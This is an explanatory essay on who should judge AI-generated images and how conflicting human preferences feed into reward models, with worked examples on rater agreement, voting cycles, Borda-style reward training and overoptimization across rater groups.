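People who wrote the prompt probably judge images somewhat differently from third-party raters. Someone who types "a castle at night" might want a haunted ruin for a Halloween invitation, which a third-party rater would have to guess from four words. The prompt writer may also have unusual taste, or may like a picture more because they helped to make it.

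### How Pick-a-Pic collects authors' choices

Kirstain and colleagues built a web app for making images and invited people on Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit to use it. A user writes a prompt, sees two images, and either picks one or calls a tie. After a pick, a new image replaces the rejected one. This repeats until the user changes the prompt.

The researchers also tried showing four images at once and showing two without a tie option. They chose two images with a tie option because users were more engaged and raters agreed more often. To limit careless answers, they banned people who judged unreasonably fast or ran several copies of the app at the same time.

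At the time of the Pick-a-Pic paper, 6,394 users had made 968,965 judgements on images from 66,798 prompts. Wu and colleagues calculate in their HPD v2 paper that prompts appearing more than 50 times account for 34.9% of Pick-a-Pic's examples but only 4.7% of its distinct prompts. When training PickScore, Kirstain and colleagues partly corrected for this imbalance by giving each example less weight the more often its prompt appeared.

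The app's design makes it hard to study how consistently prompt writers judge images. A rejected image doesn't come back, so users can't reverse a choice. The winning image also stays in view between rounds, and some users may keep choosing it out of habit.

### Can other people predict the author's choice?

Kirstain and colleagues tested this on 500 pairs of images, each from a different user and prompt. Their "human experts" were their own friends and colleagues, who chose an image or called a tie without knowing why the user had written the prompt. An expert's answer earned one point if it matched the user's, half a point if only one of them had called a tie, and nothing if they had chosen different images.

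The experts scored 68.0%, PickScore scored 70.5%, and random guessing scored 56.8%. The chance score is probably above 50% because of the ties. Someone who called every pair a tie would get a full point whenever the author had also called a tie, and half a point otherwise. If authors called a tie on a fraction t of the pairs, the result would be:

score for always calling a tie = t + (1 − t)/2 = (1 + t)/2

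This equals 56.8% if t is 13.6%. On that assumption, and if the experts never called a tie, they chose the author's preferred image in about 71% of the pairs where the author had a preference.

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test on an earlier dataset, HPD v1, in *Better Aligning Text-to-Image Models with Human Preference*. Its images come from a channel on Discord, a chat platform, where users sent prompts to a bot that made pictures with Stable Diffusion. The bot usually returned four images, and the researchers counted the one a user sent back for refinement as that user's preferred image. The dataset contains 25,205 such choices, made by 2,659 users between December 2022 and January 2023. When other people tried to pick the image the user had chosen, they were right 42.0% of the time, compared with 26.1% for random guessing.

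Third-party raters don't agree much with each other either. In another experiment by Wu and colleagues, participants compared 398 pairs of images, each with one image from DALL·E and one from Stable Diffusion, and agreed 63.5% of the time. Raters hired by Xu and colleagues agreed 65.3% of the time. The 71% estimate for Pick-a-Pic is higher, but it leaves out the pairs that prompt writers found too close to call.

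A better test would have several third-party raters judge the same Pick-a-Pic pairs. If they agreed with each other 80% of the time but with the people who wrote the prompts only 71% of the time, that would show that prompt writers judge differently.

### What "superhuman" means here

Kirstain and colleagues call PickScore's performance "superhuman", but they explain that the humans it outperformed knew nothing about the prompt writer's idea or motivation. PickScore could not have outperformed the prompt writers themselves, because the test counts whatever they chose as correct.

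PickScore's lead over the experts is also small. On 500 pairs, 2.5 percentage points amounts to 12.5 out of 500 possible points, and each score has a margin of error of about four percentage points. Kirstain and colleagues report a much smaller uncertainty for PickScore, but they measured it by training the model three times, so it doesn't include chance variation in which pairs were in the test.

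PickScore had also trained on 583,747 examples from the app, while the experts had no comparable practice. Suppose 70% of people who ask for a castle at night want it to look frightening. A reward model can learn this from authors' choices and be right 70% of the time, while a person who doesn't know what most authors want would be right only half the time. But the model would still be wrong about everyone who wanted a cheerful castle, because it couldn't identify them from the prompt.

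The result for HPD v1 was similar. A reward model trained on 20,205 of the users' choices picked the user's image 43.5% of the time, slightly more often than human participants did. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the diversity of human preferences, but the model's training could also explain it. The comparison would be fairer if the participants could first study a few hundred of the users' choices.

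### Intent, taste and inconsistency

Kirstain and colleagues argue that PickScore's lead shows the importance of using real users rather than expert annotators as the ground truth. How strongly the experts' errors support this depends on what caused them. The prompt's writer may have wanted something the prompt didn't mention, or may have had different taste, and in either case their choice contains information that a third-party rater can't supply. But the writer may also have been undecided and might have chosen the other image a minute later, in which case the choice is noise.

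Authors' inconsistency could explain a fair amount of the gap. Suppose authors choose the image they really prefer with probability c, the same for every pair. They would then repeat a choice with probability c² + (1 − c)². If they repeated 75% of their choices, about the rate estimated earlier for people judging abstract paintings, c would be about 0.85. Even someone who knew exactly which image each author preferred would match only about 85% of the recorded choices.

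In that case, experts who matched 71% of the author's choices would have identified the author's real preference in about 80% of pairs. Differences in intent and taste would then affect about 20% of pairs, compared with 29% if authors were perfectly consistent.

Researchers could separate the causes by asking prompt writers to write down what they want before they see any images, and to judge some of the same pairs again later to measure their consistency. One group of third-party raters would see only the prompt, while a second group would also read the writer's note. If the second group agreed with the writers more often than the first did, unstated intent would explain that part of the gap. Any disagreement left after allowing for the writers' inconsistency would come mainly from taste, or from attachment to their own images.

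Nobody appears to have run this experiment with generated images, but a few studies cover parts of it. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) had one member of a community rate some images again after six months. Most changes were to a neighbouring score. After looking at examples of changed ratings, the researchers concluded that the rater had become more sensitive to errors in how the images represented the community, not that the images were ambiguous. A changed rating can therefore reflect a changed standard as well as indecision. But this was one person, who was rating images for a dataset and not choosing a picture for their own use.

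Telling third-party raters the intent may not be enough either. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026), annotators applied criteria that someone else had written. One criterion said that the body of a guide cane, used by blind people, must have white "sections". An annotator took this to mean at least two, but the rubric's designer would have accepted one. The researchers could fix this by changing a few words, but other misunderstandings arose because the annotators lacked background that the designer had.

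A prompt author and a third-party rater can also seem to differ in taste when the rater doesn't know what the prompt refers to. Someone who asks for a minor Star Wars character knows what the character looks like, but a rater may not. In the study by Eldesokey and colleagues, raters answered "unsure" far less often once they could see reference images.

### Guessing from a person's earlier choices

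Another way to inform third-party raters is to show them what the prompt's writer liked before. In *Learning User Preferences for Image Generation Models*, Mo, Ba and colleagues (2025) asked ten human experts to infer a person's preferences from reference images and then predict which of two new images the person preferred. The experts were right in 57.6% of 200 cases, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers' model, which also used the person's earlier choices, scored 60.5%, and the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 48.0%.

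The experts were almost certainly guessing the preferences of real people. Mo and colleagues describe the 200 cases as a random sample of test cases, in the part of the paper that uses a later version of Pick-a-Pic, and the test set there contains 70 users. The paper's 30 simulated users, each a copy of Claude with assigned likes and dislikes, belong to a separate experiment on generating images.

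With only 200 cases, the model's lead over the experts could be luck, and Claude's score is consistent with guessing. The experts did only slightly better than chance, even though they had information that the friends and colleagues of Kirstain's team lacked. However, the experts' pairs were probably harder. On Mo and colleagues' full test set, PickScore was right only 57.7% of the time, and their own model 61.7%.

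The experts may also not have seen the prompts. Mo and colleagues' instructions to Claude included the reference images and the two candidates, but not the prompt. Someone who usually likes dark landscapes may want a bright product photo today, and a judge couldn't know that without the prompt.

The results for PAT on Pick-a-Pic users suggest that a person's earlier choices help when a model has enough of them. But these choices are mainly evidence of the person's taste, and a model can't infer from them an intention the person has never acted on.

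### Do people overrate their own images?

Someone who writes a prompt may know what they wanted but still be a biased judge of the result. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Redmiles (2024) tested this in *Public Opinions About Copyright for AI-Generated Art* with an online art competition involving 432 participants. Some used the image generator DALL·E 3 to make a portrait, a landscape or an abstract image, and submitted the version they liked best. These participants scored their own image from 0 ("very bad") to 10 ("very good"), and about 13 other people also scored it.

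Creators rated their own images 1.99 points higher than people who only judged, and 1.74 points higher than people who had also made an image of their own. These gaps are large, since scores in the study averaged 6.62 with a standard deviation of 2.40. The judges could see the creator's prompts and all the creator's images, so most of them probably had a reasonable idea of what the creator was trying to do.

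The creators had a financial reason to rate their own images generously, however, because the ten highest-rated submissions each won $25 and a place in an online exhibition. If money was the main motive, they might also have marked down their rivals, but Lima and colleagues found that people who had entered an image scored other people's images about as highly as those who hadn't.

The creators also picked the image they liked best, so their own taste would make them score it higher than other people did, even without bias. This may not explain the whole gap, because creators typically made only two images before choosing, and the gap remained similar when the researchers accounted for how many images each creator had made. A clearer test would compare creators' and judges' scores for all of the creator's images, including the rejected ones, with no prize at stake.

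Effort may increase the effect. In an online experiment with 174 people in Germany, Mehler, Ellenrieder and Buxmann (*The Influence of Effort on the Perceived Value of Generative AI*) found that people valued images more when making them with AI had taken more human effort. Psychologists call this the IKEA effect. Joshi and Vogel (2024), in *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help*, found that people felt a short story was more their own when they had written a longer prompt for it. Long image prompts might have a similar effect, though people can feel that an image is theirs without thinking it's good.

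This bias matters much less for choices between two images from the same prompt, such as those in Pick-a-Pic, because a general fondness for one's own images, like a rater's overall generosity, raises both images equally. Users could still favor one image if they become attached to a winner they have kept for several rounds. The bias would also distort comparisons between an author's image and someone else's, and studies that collect separate scores from authors and third-party raters.

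### Datasets with different judges

The best-known datasets of image preferences differ in who judged the images, and some mix authors with third-party raters.

| Dataset | Who judged | How they judged |
|---|---|---|
| HPD v1 | Prompt authors | Sent one image back to a bot for refinement |
| Pick-a-Pic | Prompt authors | Chose between two images or called a tie |
| ImageReward | Hired raters | Ranked images from other people's prompts |
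| HPD v2 | Hired raters | Ranked images from rewritten prompts and photo captions |
| HPDv3 | Both | Hired raters voted on pairs; Midjourney users selected their own images |

HPD v1 records which images Discord users sent back to a bot, but nobody asked the users which image was best. A user might send back an image with a good composition and a malformed hand, hoping that the bot would fix the hand. A user who disliked all four images might send nothing back, leaving no record of the failure in the dataset.

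Wu and colleagues used a reward model trained on these choices by prompt writers to fine-tune Stable Diffusion. Five third-party raters then compared the new images with the original model's and chose the ones that better satisfied the prompt writer's intention, which they could only infer from the prompt. The fine-tuned model won the majority vote for 72 of 100 prompts.

For their next dataset, HPD v2, Wu and colleagues hired 50 raters and 7 quality checkers. They took many of the prompts from real users but had ChatGPT rewrite them. About 15% of the original prompts in the source they drew on named the artist Greg Rutkowski, and 28.5% mentioned ArtStation, a website where artists show their work. Wu and colleagues considered it unfair to test generators on these words, because a generator that hadn't seen them in training might not respond to them.

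Rewriting the prompts removed content as well as style words. One user's prompt for a Star Wars portrait included both the actor Robert Redford and the character Jacen Solo. ChatGPT rewrote it as a request for a digital painting of a sad Jacen Solo in a biomechanical suit and left Redford out. Since the generators worked from the new text, a rater would have no reason to mark down an image that looked nothing like Redford.

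The rewritten prompts are easier to judge, but no user had asked for exactly those images. HPD v2 therefore shows which images raters preferred for a given description, but not whether the person who wrote the original prompt would have been satisfied.

For the HPDv3 dataset, Ma and colleagues combined hired raters' votes with choices by users of the image generator Midjourney. They collected 331,955 Midjourney images from Discord and treated each user's selection as a preference label. If each prompt contributed four images and the selected image counted as better than the other three, these users supplied about 249,000 of the dataset's 1.17 million comparisons.

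Ma and colleagues trained HPSv3 on choices by Midjourney users, who wrote their own prompts, and by groups of hired raters. They used the hired raters' pairs only when the confidence score was above 95%, which removed pairs on which the raters were divided. But one Midjourney user's selection was enough to create a label, even if most people would have chosen another image. HPSv3 receives only the prompt and the image, so it can't learn separate standards for prompt writers and hired raters.

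### Does it matter whose choices a reward model learns?

Tests by Kirstain and colleagues offer some evidence that people who wrote the prompt judge differently from third-party raters. ImageReward, trained on hired raters' judgments, correctly predicted 61.1% of Pick-a-Pic users' choices between images made from their own prompts. The HPD v1 reward model, trained on Discord users' choices about their own prompts, predicted 66.7% despite having far fewer training examples.

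The difference also appeared when Kirstain and colleagues ranked 45 versions of image generators using about 14,000 choices by the people who wrote the prompts. The HPD v1 model's ranking had a correlation of 0.67 with that ranking, compared with 0.49 for ImageReward. PickScore reached 0.79, but it had the advantage of training on data from the same app.

These results fit the idea that a model learns things from prompt writers' choices that it doesn't learn from hired raters' choices, such as what people usually want but leave out of their prompts. However, Kirstain and colleagues caution that the reward models also differ in size, design and training data. ImageReward's raters were instructed to put image quality above prompt fidelity in most cases, while prompt writers could weigh the two as they liked. To isolate the effect of authorship, researchers could collect both groups' choices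 on the same image pairs and train two otherwise identical reward models, one on each set.

### Which judge should developers trust?

When people write a prompt to make an image for themselves, their judgment of it should count for more than a third-party rater's. A developer who wants satisfied users needs to know whether someone who asked for a castle got the castle they had in mind, which the rater can only guess.

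Many images are meant for other people, though. If a shop owner makes a poster, how much the owner likes it matters less than whether passers-by notice it and understand what the shop sells. Third-party raters have less reason to be attached to the poster. Several of them can also judge the same image, which shows how much opinions differ, while the prompt's author usually gives a single answer.

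Hired raters are often a poor substitute for an image's audience. They usually see the prompt and follow the developer's rules about which faults matter most, while someone walking past a shop's poster sees only the image. To find out what that audience thinks, a developer would have to recruit people like the shop's customers and hide the prompt from them.

The people who wrote the prompts in existing datasets aren't typical of all users. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that HPD v1 reflects the preferences of people active in one Discord community, and that experienced Stable Diffusion users wrote many of its prompts. Such users may have learned to phrase requests in ways that suit the generator, and they may tolerate faults that would put off a beginner. Replacing hired raters with these users therefore changes who is judging as well as how well the judges know the prompt.

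For the poster, a developer could ask the shop owner whether the image shows the right products and has the intended mood, and ask potential customers whether it would catch their attention.

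## Can conflicting judgements be combined into one gold ranking?

Developers can always turn conflicting judgements into one ranking, but the ranking depends on the method as well as the raters. With the usual methods for images, it mostly reflects the majority's judgements.

### When majorities go in circles

Suppose three raters rank the same three images:

- Ana: X, Y, Z
- Ben: Y, Z, X
- Cleo: Z, X, Y

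Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo compare three images, X, Y and Z. Ana and Cleo prefer X to Y, Ana and Ben prefer Y to Z, and Ben and Cleo prefer Z to X. Each image loses to another by two votes to one, so every possible ranking contradicts at least one majority. This is called a Condorcet cycle. None of the raters made a mistake, so hiring more careful ones wouldn't remove the cycle.

A knockout would produce a winner, but the winner would depend on which pair was compared first. If X faces Y first, X wins and then loses to Z. If Y faces Z first, Y wins and then loses to X. The Bradley-Terry formula gives all three images the same score because each wins half its votes overall, so it predicts an even split on every pair when the real split is two to one.

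The economist Kenneth Arrow showed that the problem goes beyond majority voting. His theorem, which he first published in 1950, concerns a finite group of people who each rank at least three options. In its standard form, it sets three conditions for a rule that turns their rankings into a group ranking:

- The rule gives a complete and consistent group ranking for every possible combination of individual rankings. If the group ranks X above Y and Y above Z, it also ranks X above Z.
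- If everyone prefers X to Y, the group ranks X above Y.
- The group's ranking of X and Y depends only on how each person ranks X against Y, and not on where anyone places Z.

Arrow proved that only a dictatorship, in which one person's preferences decide the group's ranking whatever everyone else prefers, meets all three conditions. Any other rule breaks at least one condition for some combinations of preferences.

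Some disagreements still allow a consistent majority ranking, though. Suppose images differ only in colour saturation, and each rater likes an image less the further it is from their favourite level. The economist Duncan Black showed that majorities then can't form a cycle if the number of raters is odd. Most generated images differ in many ways at once, so this guarantee rarely applies.

### How often do cycles occur?

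Raters share some of their taste, which should make cycles rarer. If three raters ranked three images completely at random, their majorities would form a cycle 5.6% of the time. If each rater instead had a 55% chance of following a shared ranking and otherwise ranked at random, two raters would agree on about 65% of pairs, as Xu and colleagues' raters did, and three raters would produce a cycle 2.4% of the time. In a very large panel, cycles would disappear because the majority on every pair would match the shared ranking.

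Even a low rate can add up, however. A set of 64 images contains 41,664 trios, and 2.4% of those is about 1,000.

Shared taste also protects less against cycles when private tastes fall into groups. Suppose a large population splits evenly between Ana's, Ben's and Cleo's rankings, and another group joins with the ranking X, Y, Z. The cycle lasts until the new group makes up a quarter of all raters.

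Nobody seems to have published a count of cycles among generated images. The HPD v2 test set would suit such a count, because ten raters ranked all the images for each of its 400 prompts, giving about 37,200 trios of images from the same prompt. The count would have to allow for ties, and for cycles that arise by chance when ten raters rank closely matched images.

The nearest evidence comes from comparisons of models instead of images. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair, 2026) examined public votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two AI models. On a task that involved interpreting images, the votes formed a cycle in which Gemini 2.0 Flash beat Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Pro beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat Gemini 2.0 Flash. A fourth model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, beat all the others, so the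 voters still had a clear favourite.

Gharat and colleagues say that such cycles are quite common in real preference data, but that every dataset they tested had one model that beat all the others. Votes on text-to-image models from the research group TigerLab produced a complete ranking with no cycles. This is mildly reassuring for people who rank generators, but it is weak evidence about individual images, because a generator's win rate averages over many prompts, and cycles on different prompts could cancel out.

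Two studies of language models include cyclic preferences, but the researchers constructed the cycles. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) and *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) both took responses with separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, then changed which quality they compared from one pair to the next. One response might beat another on honesty and lose to a third on helpfulness. These datasets test whether a model can learn a cycle. A model that gives each response a single score can't, because any ranking gets at least one of the three pairs wrong. The datasets don't show how often people's own choices form cycles.

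### When the minority cares more

A vote can also give a clear result that leaves people worse off on average. Suppose 60% of people would gain 1 point of satisfaction if they got image A instead of image B, because A has slightly better lighting. The other 40% would lose 3 points, because A also contains a realistic spider. A wins the vote, but the average effect of choosing it is:

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−3) = −0.6

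Suppose raters prefer image A, which shows a spider, to image B by 60 to 40. Choosing A lowers average satisfaction if people in the minority lose, on average, more than 1.5 times what people in the majority gain. Pairwise choices don't show whether this is the case, because the vote would be 60 to 40 whether the minority hated spiders or barely minded them.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are US aid for low-income students. Training on their choices makes the chatbot mention the grants less. This benefits most users slightly, but some students miss information they need to afford college.

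They also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average satisfaction from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. The usual training does produce the right order, however, if people's reactions vary around the average in the same way for every image, and independently from one image to the next. That condition might roughly hold for four similar landscapes, but it fails when one image is bland and another is divisive.

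Scores would record how strongly raters feel. Arrow's theorem doesn't rule out averaging them, because it concerns rules that use only rankings. But averaging assumes a point means the same to everyone. A rater who uses the whole scale would count for more than one who stays near the middle, and anyone who wanted more influence could exaggerate. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences can be dangerous.

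### Reward models as a voting rule

Developers who train a reward model on many people's choices are in effect running an election. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the usual Bradley-Terry training ranks options by their Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point from each voter for every rival that the voter ranks lower. This produces the same order as ranking candidates by their average win rate against the others.

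The scores rank images by their average win rate because, at the best fit, each image's predicted average win rate matches its actual one. Raising an image's score raises its predicted win rate against every other image, so an image with a higher actual average must have a higher score. This holds for any difference between raters that the reward model can't observe, including their identity, mood or instructions.

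The Borda winner can lose to another image in a direct vote. Suppose 60% of raters rank three images A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. B wins the Borda count, even though 60% of raters prefer A to B.

| Image | Win rate against A | Win rate against B | Win rate against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

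A beats both rivals, but a reward model would score B highest. This could be better, since every rater ranks B first or second and 40% rank A last.

However, B's lead depends on C. If the developer removed C from the data, A would have the higher score, even though nobody had changed their mind about A or B. The Borda count therefore breaks Arrow's condition that the order of two options shouldn't depend on a third. In an image dataset, adding a weak generator whose pictures resemble B, but are worse, can raise B's score above A's.

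Raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% who like A best pretended to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would win. Contractors have little reason to do this, but users who want a generator to favour their own style might.

The proof assumes unlimited data, an equal chance of comparing any two options, and a reward model that can give each option any score. In real image datasets, raters compare only images from the same prompt, most pairs get few votes, and the reward model must apply what it learns from one prompt to others. The model therefore only approximates a Borda count, and the developer's choice of pairs can change the ranking.

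### What a tied vote can hide

If half of raters choose image A and half choose image B, they may all be indifferent, or half may always prefer A and the other half B. A developer can offer either image if users are indifferent, but if they are split, offering only one will disappoint half of them.

Asking the same raters again, unlike adding new ones, shows whether they are indifferent or split into opposed groups, just as it separates private taste from noise. Indifferent raters would repeat their choice only 50% of the time, while members of opposed groups would repeat it every time.

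Most real cases probably lie in between. Let p be the probability that a particular person chooses A. If the average of p across raters is one half, then:

repeat rate = 1/2 + 2 × (variance of p across raters)

A repeat rate of 80% would mean a variance of 0.15, compared with a maximum of 0.25 for two completely opposed groups. The images should switch sides the second time they are shown, so that a rater who always clicks on the left doesn't look consistent.

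Existing datasets often lack the annotator records this test needs. Wu and colleagues state in their HPD v2 documentation that they didn't track which annotator made each choice, so nobody could use that data to check whether the people who disagreed about one prompt also disagreed about similar ones.

### Majority votes and averages

Majority vote is the simplest way to combine judgements. In one of their comparisons, Xu and colleagues counted the image most people preferred as the better one. A vote of five to four then produces the same label as a vote of nine to zero.

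When labels are decided by majority vote, adding raters makes the minority harder to see. Suppose 60% of a population prefers image A in many similar pairs. With one rater per pair, B gets 40% of the labels, and a reward model could learn the 60–40 split. If the developer takes the majority of nine raters, B gets 27%, and with 99 raters it gets about 2%. The labels become a more reliable record of what most people want, but a reward model trained on them would treat a moderate preference as nearly unanimous.

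Averages keep more information, since a strong dislike can pull an image's score down. But researchers sometimes remove the most extreme scores first. In *Z-Reward*, Jin, Cai and colleagues (2026) built a test set for an Alibaba reward model by collecting several scores for each image and dropping the highest and lowest before combining the rest. If five raters gave an image 1, 4, 4, 4 and 5, the average would rise from 3.6 to 4. The 1 might come from a careless rater or from someone who strongly disliked the picture, but the procedure drops it either way.

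### Discarding disputed pairs

Developers can also drop the pairs that divide raters. Ma and colleagues trained HPSv3 on hired raters' pairs only if a confidence score, which they don't define, exceeded 95%. This makes sense if raters disagree mostly out of carelessness, but if they disagree because their tastes differ, the reward model gets no direct evidence about the choices that divide them.

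Filtering can also make the remaining data look more one-sided than people's preferences are. Suppose 70% of people prefer A in each of many similar pairs, and a developer keeps a pair only if at least eight of nine raters agree. The developer would keep about 20% of the pairs, and A would win 99.8% of those. A reward model trained on them would learn to predict that almost everyone prefers A, although only 70% of people do.

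Disputed choices probably still reached HPSv3 by other routes. Its training mix of about 1.52 million pairs included 350,000 from Pick-a-Pic, 120,000 from ImageReward's dataset and 150,000 choices by Midjourney users. Most of these pairs, which make up 41% of the total, record one person's judgement, so they couldn't be filtered by agreement between raters. For another 250,000 pairs, Ma and colleagues trained a separate model on a hand-picked "golden" set and used it to select examples from HPD v2. They don't say what criterion they used for the selection. If the model favoured pairs on which its own predictions matched the labels, it would have removed minority choices along with mistakes.

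*When Preferences Diverge* (2025) adjusts how a generator learns from each pair instead of deleting pairs. It describes minority data in Pick-a-Pic as a problem, and first tests its method on artificial "minority" samples made by reversing some of the labels. These reversed labels are wrong by construction, so success on this test shows that the method copes with errors. But a Pick-a-Pic user who chose an unpopular image may have actually preferred it.

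### Predicting a range of scores

Some reward models predict a range of scores for an image instead of a single number. The range could preserve disagreement among raters, depending on what it represents.

HPSv3 treats each image's score as a draw from a bell curve and predicts the curve's mean and spread. To predict which of two images people will prefer, it averages the Bradley-Terry probability over both curves. If each curve has a standard deviation of 2, a two-point lead gives the higher-scoring image about a 73% chance of being preferred, compared with 88% if each image had a single fixed score. The reward model can therefore give probabilities closer to 50% for difficult pairs.

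Ma and colleagues introduced the spread to reduce the effect of annotators' uncertainty and errors, so they treat it mainly as a measure of label noise. Compared with the ordinary loss, it raised accuracy from 70.6% to 72.8% on Pick-a-Pic and from 76.3% to 76.9% on HPDv3. These gains don't show that the spread matches how much people differ, and the confidence filter had already removed many of the pairs that would have shown whether it does. A single bell curve also can't describe ratings of an image that half the raters love and half hate, because it would make a middle score the most likely when nobody holds that opinion.

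Z-Reward predicts the probability of each score from 1 to 5, separately for prompt fidelity, realism, aesthetics and physical plausibility. A large model reasons about the image before giving these probabilities, and a smaller one learns to reproduce them without the reasoning. Most training images had only one human score for each quality, so neither model was trained on the spread of scores from a group of raters. Jin and colleagues say the distribution is the model's prediction, not an observed distribution of annotators' scores.

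The annotation process would also have hidden much of any real disagreement. Raters matched each image to 15 to 20 examples for every score level, quality checkers reviewed the results, and only raters whose audited accuracy passed a threshold could contribute to the training set. This helps raters apply the same standard, but it makes it hard for those with a different standard to express it.

When Jin and colleagues used Z-Reward to train a generator, they used only the average of the predicted distribution, which hides any split in opinion. In the final comparison, professional annotators preferred the trained generator to the original by a net 41.3 percentage points (wins minus losses). Even with this large improvement, the original generator's image could have won up to 29% of the comparisons.

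The distributional method of Siththaranjan and colleagues comes closer to using disagreement. They tested it on chatbot responses that some raters had judged for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The response itself explained 89% or 77% of the variation in predicted scores when they trained on either kind of judgement alone, but only 53% when they mixed the two. The method had therefore detected a real conflict without data on which question each rater had answered.

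They then ranked responses by a score near the bottom of each predicted range. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, the ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time, compared with 13% for the most cautious version. The cautious version's accuracy at judging helpfulness was only two points lower. A developer could use the same approach to avoid images that a minority strongly dislikes. But it would also penalize images whose scores vary because raters were careless, since it doesn't separate noise from lasting differences between people.

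### Seeking an equilibrium instead of a ranking

Researchers can also train a generator without assuming that people's preferences form a ranking. Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Towards General Preference Alignment*, treat training as a game between two image generators. Each produces an image for the same prompt, and a preference function gives the probability that people will prefer one image to the other. At a Nash equilibrium, neither generator can raise its win rate by changing its images.

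For Ana, Ben and Cleo, the equilibrium is to produce X, Y and Z equally often. Any single image would win exactly half its votes against that mixture, so none could beat it. Each rater would get their favourite a third of the time, which seems fairer than choosing an arbitrary winner.

But an equilibrium doesn't always protect minorities. If 60% of people always prefer A to B, the best strategy is to produce A every time, and the other 40% never get the image they want. In the earlier example with three images, the equilibrium would also choose A, while the Borda count chose B. Hu and colleagues add a penalty for moving too far from the original generator, which would preserve some variety, but only in proportion to how often the original produced each kind of image.

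Their experiments also don't test the method on conflicting human preferences. During training, their generator made eight images per prompt, and five automatic scorers, including PickScore and ImageReward, each ranked them. The image with the best average rank became the positive example, and the one with the worst became the negative. Averaging ranks is a Borda count with the five scorers as voters, and it can't produce a cycle among the eight images. To support the claim that preferences can be cyclic, they cite work from 1954 and 1969, which predates image generators.

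The same five scorers rated the results. On Pick-a-Pic prompts, the trained version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 beat the original in 78.5% of comparisons on average, compared with 74.8% for a similar method based on Bradley-Terry. The new method may have scored higher because its training suited these scorers better, and the scores can't show whether the people a single ranking would overrule liked its images more.

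## Does the verdict that a reward was overoptimized depend on who judges?

The verdict can depend on who judges. If further training makes the images look worse to everyone, any panel of attentive people should notice. But when some people find the images better and others find them worse, the verdict depends on how many people from each group the researchers asked. Researchers can't distinguish these two cases using pooled results.

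Common definitions don't separate them either. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) describes reward hacking, another name for overoptimization, as scores that rise while "humans judge the images to be of lower quality". Hong and colleagues define it as scoring well on the proxy while doing poorly on the "true goal". Neither definition covers the case where half the raters like the result and half don't.

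### Two groups with different peaks

The numbers in this example are invented. It uses the curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-n sampling, in which gold rises and then falls as the distance d from the original generator grows. Suppose two groups of people judge the same generator. Group 1's gold is d(2 − 0.25d), and group 2's is d(1 − 0.25d). The last column gives the average for a panel with equal numbers from each group.

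| Distance d | Group 1 | Group 2 | Equal pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original generator) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.75 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 3.00 | **1.00** | 2.00 |
| 3 | 3.75 | 0.75 | **2.25** |
| 4 | **4.00** | 0 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 3.75 | −1.25 | 1.25 |

Satisfaction peaks at d = 4 for group 1, d = 2 for group 2 and d = 3 for the pool. At d = 3, group 1 is still gaining, but group 2 has already lost a quarter of its peak gain. A researcher who asked only group 2 would report overoptimization from d = 2 onwards, while one who asked only group 1 would not report it until d = 4. With best-of-n sampling, going from d = 2 to d = 3 means keeping the best of about 22,000 images instead of about 150.

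The mix of raters recruited also moves the pooled peak. If a fraction s of the panel comes from group 1, the pool peaks at d = 2(1 + s), so the peak is at 3.5 when three-quarters of the raters belong to group 1 and at 2.5 when a quarter do. Even with equal numbers, the peak depends on how the researchers compare the strength of the two groups' feelings. Doubling every value for group 2, on the theory that its members care twice as much, moves the pooled peak from 3 to about 2.7 without changing either group's own peak.

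The example also shows why it isn't enough to compare the final generator with the original. At d = 3, both groups still prefer the optimized images to the original ones, so a developer who made only that comparison would see no problem. But group 2 liked the images at d = 2 more. Overoptimization begins where gold starts to fall, which can be long before the images become worse than the original ones.

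### Worse for everyone or worse for some

In the example, both groups gain until d = 2 and both lose after d = 4. Past d = 4, the average falls however the groups are weighted, so we can say that training has gone too far without a single gold standard. Between 2 and 4, one group gains while the other loses, so whether the reward is overoptimized depends on how much weight each group gets.

A pooled score can rise or fall while some raters' scores move the other way. Researchers have to look at groups of raters separately to see this, and even then a group's average can hide members who disagree with it.

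Judges are more likely to agree on some faults than on others. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, examined 205 failures of a generator they had trained on a mix of rewards. Two kinds recurred. The generator added garbled text that nobody had requested, and it drifted towards photorealism when the prompt asked for another style, such as a storybook illustration in the manner of Elsa Beskow. Few people who wrote those prompts would probably be pleased with either.

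Whether added decoration is a fault depends on what the person wanted. Ban and colleagues consider an added woman or some flowers a legitimate creative choice when the prompt asks for a country road in an Impressionist style, but the same additions could spoil a picture that someone wanted to be minimalist. Ban and colleagues therefore had a language model label each prompt as strict, neutral or open, and penalized unrequested content only when the label was strict.

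To check the labels, two of the researchers labelled 400 prompts without seeing the model's answers. They agreed with the model on 77.8% of prompts when choosing among all three labels, and on 89.5% when deciding only whether a prompt was strict, meaning that extra content should count against an image.

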